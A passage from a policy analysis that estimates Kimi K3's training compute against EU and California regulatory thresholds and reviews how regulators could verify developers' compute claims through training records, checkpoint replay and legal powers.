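The multiplier mainly accounts for attention. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, 24 of K3's 93 layers use full attention. Moonshot trained K3 on passages of up to 8,000 tokens at first and up to a million later. The layer sizes imply that full attention adds about 3% to the rule's estimate at 8,000 tokens and about 300% or more at a million. The multiplier's range assumes that Moonshot used very long passages for only a small part of pretraining, as developers usually do.

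With these inputs, pretraining took between 1.05 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 1.9 × 10²⁵ and a 96% probability of having passed the EU's threshold. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the token count, so Moonshot could largely settle the question by publishing it. The active parameter count mattered just as much before Moonshot disclosed it. The same method gives a probability of 42% with 50 billion active parameters and 69% with 65 billion.

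Reinforcement learning further raises the probability that K3's training compute exceeded the EU's threshold. If K3 used the same number of pretraining tokens as K2, the rule of 6 puts its pretraining compute only 3% below that threshold. If each of the 51.2 million sandboxes held one attempt at a task, and each token took 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, an average of about 7,200 tokens per attempt would make up the difference. Attempts at long programming tasks could easily average 20,000 to 200,000 tokens, which would add 8.5 × 10²³ to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

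This is a rough estimate. Moonshot used some sandboxes for evaluation or for judging finished work, so there were fewer training attempts than sandboxes. But some reinforcement learning, such as training on mathematics problems, may not have needed a sandbox. The next table therefore uses a wider range for reinforcement learning, from 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It also shows the results for an investigator who expects fewer pretraining tokens.

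| Range for pretraining tokens | Chance of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, pretraining only | Chance with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15–50 trillion | 96% | 99% |
| 10–40 trillion | 79% | 90% |

Moonshot might have a legal argument for leaving out some of this compute. If the European Commission's exclusion for teacher models covers the nine specialised versions of K3 that the final model learned from, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls towards the pretraining-only figure, but not all the way, because the final model also generated and learned from its own attempts during distillation.

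Pretraining alone almost certainly did not reach California's threshold, because that would have taken 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the top of the range. Adding the assumed range for reinforcement learning still leaves the probability below 0.1%, so K3 could have passed the threshold only if Moonshot used far more compute for post-training than that range allows.

The coding company Cursor offers a precedent for this much post-training. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used to train its model came from the base, Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot also used three times as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, K3's chance of passing 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 24%. But K3's sandboxes would then have had to average about 1.4 million tokens each, more than the model can process at once. Giving this scenario a generous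 5% chance makes the overall probability about 1%.

Information about Moonshot's chips would help mainly if it showed that the company had very few. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, so a much smaller fleet would make it even less likely that K3 passed California's threshold. A larger fleet would be only weak evidence that K3 passed it, because most of the chips' time could have gone to other work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this pattern at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu.

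Moonshot has since launched a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, which Deutscher (2026) reported on in October in *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, the EU's rules would count K3's compute towards the new model's total.

### A scale of verdicts

A probability does not show whether anyone has verified the inputs behind it. A five-step scale can take both into account:

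| Verdict | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The claim breaks a limit even with every input set in its favour, and none of the usual loopholes applies | One run processed 200 billion tokens with Gemma-SEA-LION-9B in 1,350 chip-hours |
| Implausible | The claim has a probability below 5% | K3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Undetermined | The probability is between 5% and 95%, or the available checks cannot tell a true claim from a false one | Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers |
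| Consistent | The claim has a probability above 95%, or passed a check that a false claim would probably fail, but important inputs are unverified | K3 passed 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Established | Someone other than the developer measured the deciding quantity or recomputed it from reliable records | K3 has about 104 billion active parameters |

The 5% and 95% limits are conventions, and a regulator might choose stricter ones. The 99% result for K3 against the EU's threshold is rated only "consistent" because it depends on a guess about how much text Moonshot used. An investigator who used the lower token range would get 90%, which is below the 95% limit, and would have to call the claim undetermined.

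### When the false figures agree

Suppose a developer trains a model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6, this takes 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 13 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. To appear under the EU's threshold, the developer reports 15 trillion tokens, 6.6 million hours and half the actual number of training steps. The operation count and the hardware count both give 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

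If all the inputs come from a developer with a reason to lie, the verdict should be "undetermined" however well they fit together. A dishonest developer's figures would agree as well as an honest developer's, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The investigator therefore needs at least one input that the developer does not control. Released weights reveal the number of parameters, and a cloud company's invoices or an electricity supplier's records can bound the number of chip-hours. Without such records, an estimate from satellite images or benchmark scores could easily miss a claim that falsely understates the total by half. Understating it tenfold is riskier, because the developer would have to explain how a leading model learned so much from 3 trillion tokens.

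A developer just over a threshold can appear to be under it with a much smaller lie. One that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.4 × 10²⁴ and be within the Commission's 30% margin of error, so an outsider could not tell the lie from an honest mistake.

### Records that an inspector can recompute

Records from the training run could provide much stronger evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a system with three parts. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of chips.

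The developer's record would include checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in the run. An inspector would load one, repeat the next stretch of training on the recorded data and check that the result matched the next checkpoint. The inspector would only need to repeat a random sample of stretches. If a developer had faked 5% of them, repeating 60 random stretches would catch at least one fake 95% of the time.

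For a run like K3's with 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 60 stretches would take 6% of the pretraining compute. At the median estimate, that is about 800,000 H100-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. All 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 45 petabytes if each included everything needed to resume training.

Repeating the work does not give exactly the same numbers, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector therefore has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking checkpoints by repeating the work. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed how to forge such proofs with little compute.

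*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way around the rounding problem. The trainer records how it rounded certain numbers, and the inspector copies those decisions. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but the largest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and K3 has about 24,000 times as many.

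An inspector also needs to know that the recorded data is genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) checks this using the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text listed just before it, the developer may not have trained on that text. The paper's tests caught many kinds of forgery, including all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they were run on small language models, and small changes to the data are harder to detect.

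The same paper describes a way for developers to commit in advance to the random seed behind a model's starting weights. This would stop a developer from starting with a partly trained model and leaving the earlier training out of the record. A complete, verified chain from random weights to the released model would rule out hidden training steps. But it would not reveal the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which counts towards the EU's total.

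All these methods require the inspector to see the model and its data, which developers want to keep secret. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this disclosure but are far too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proving a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes.

### Regulators' powers

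A regulator can demand information that outsiders have to guess. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for its technical documentation and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

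The Commission could use these powers to raise the verdict on K3 to "established" by obtaining the token count and checking it against training logs and the cloud provider's bills. A written answer from Moonshot would not be enough, because the company could make its figures agree with one another. The threat of a fine discourages lying only if the Commission has some way to detect it.

SB 53 relies more on what developers publish and report, although it protects some employees who report violations. An employee who has seen the training logs could expose a false total that outsiders would miss in their own calculations.

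Neither law helps much if a foreign developer ignores it. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* presumes that Moonshot will not comply with the EU's or California's rules in practice, and that neither government will respond for now.
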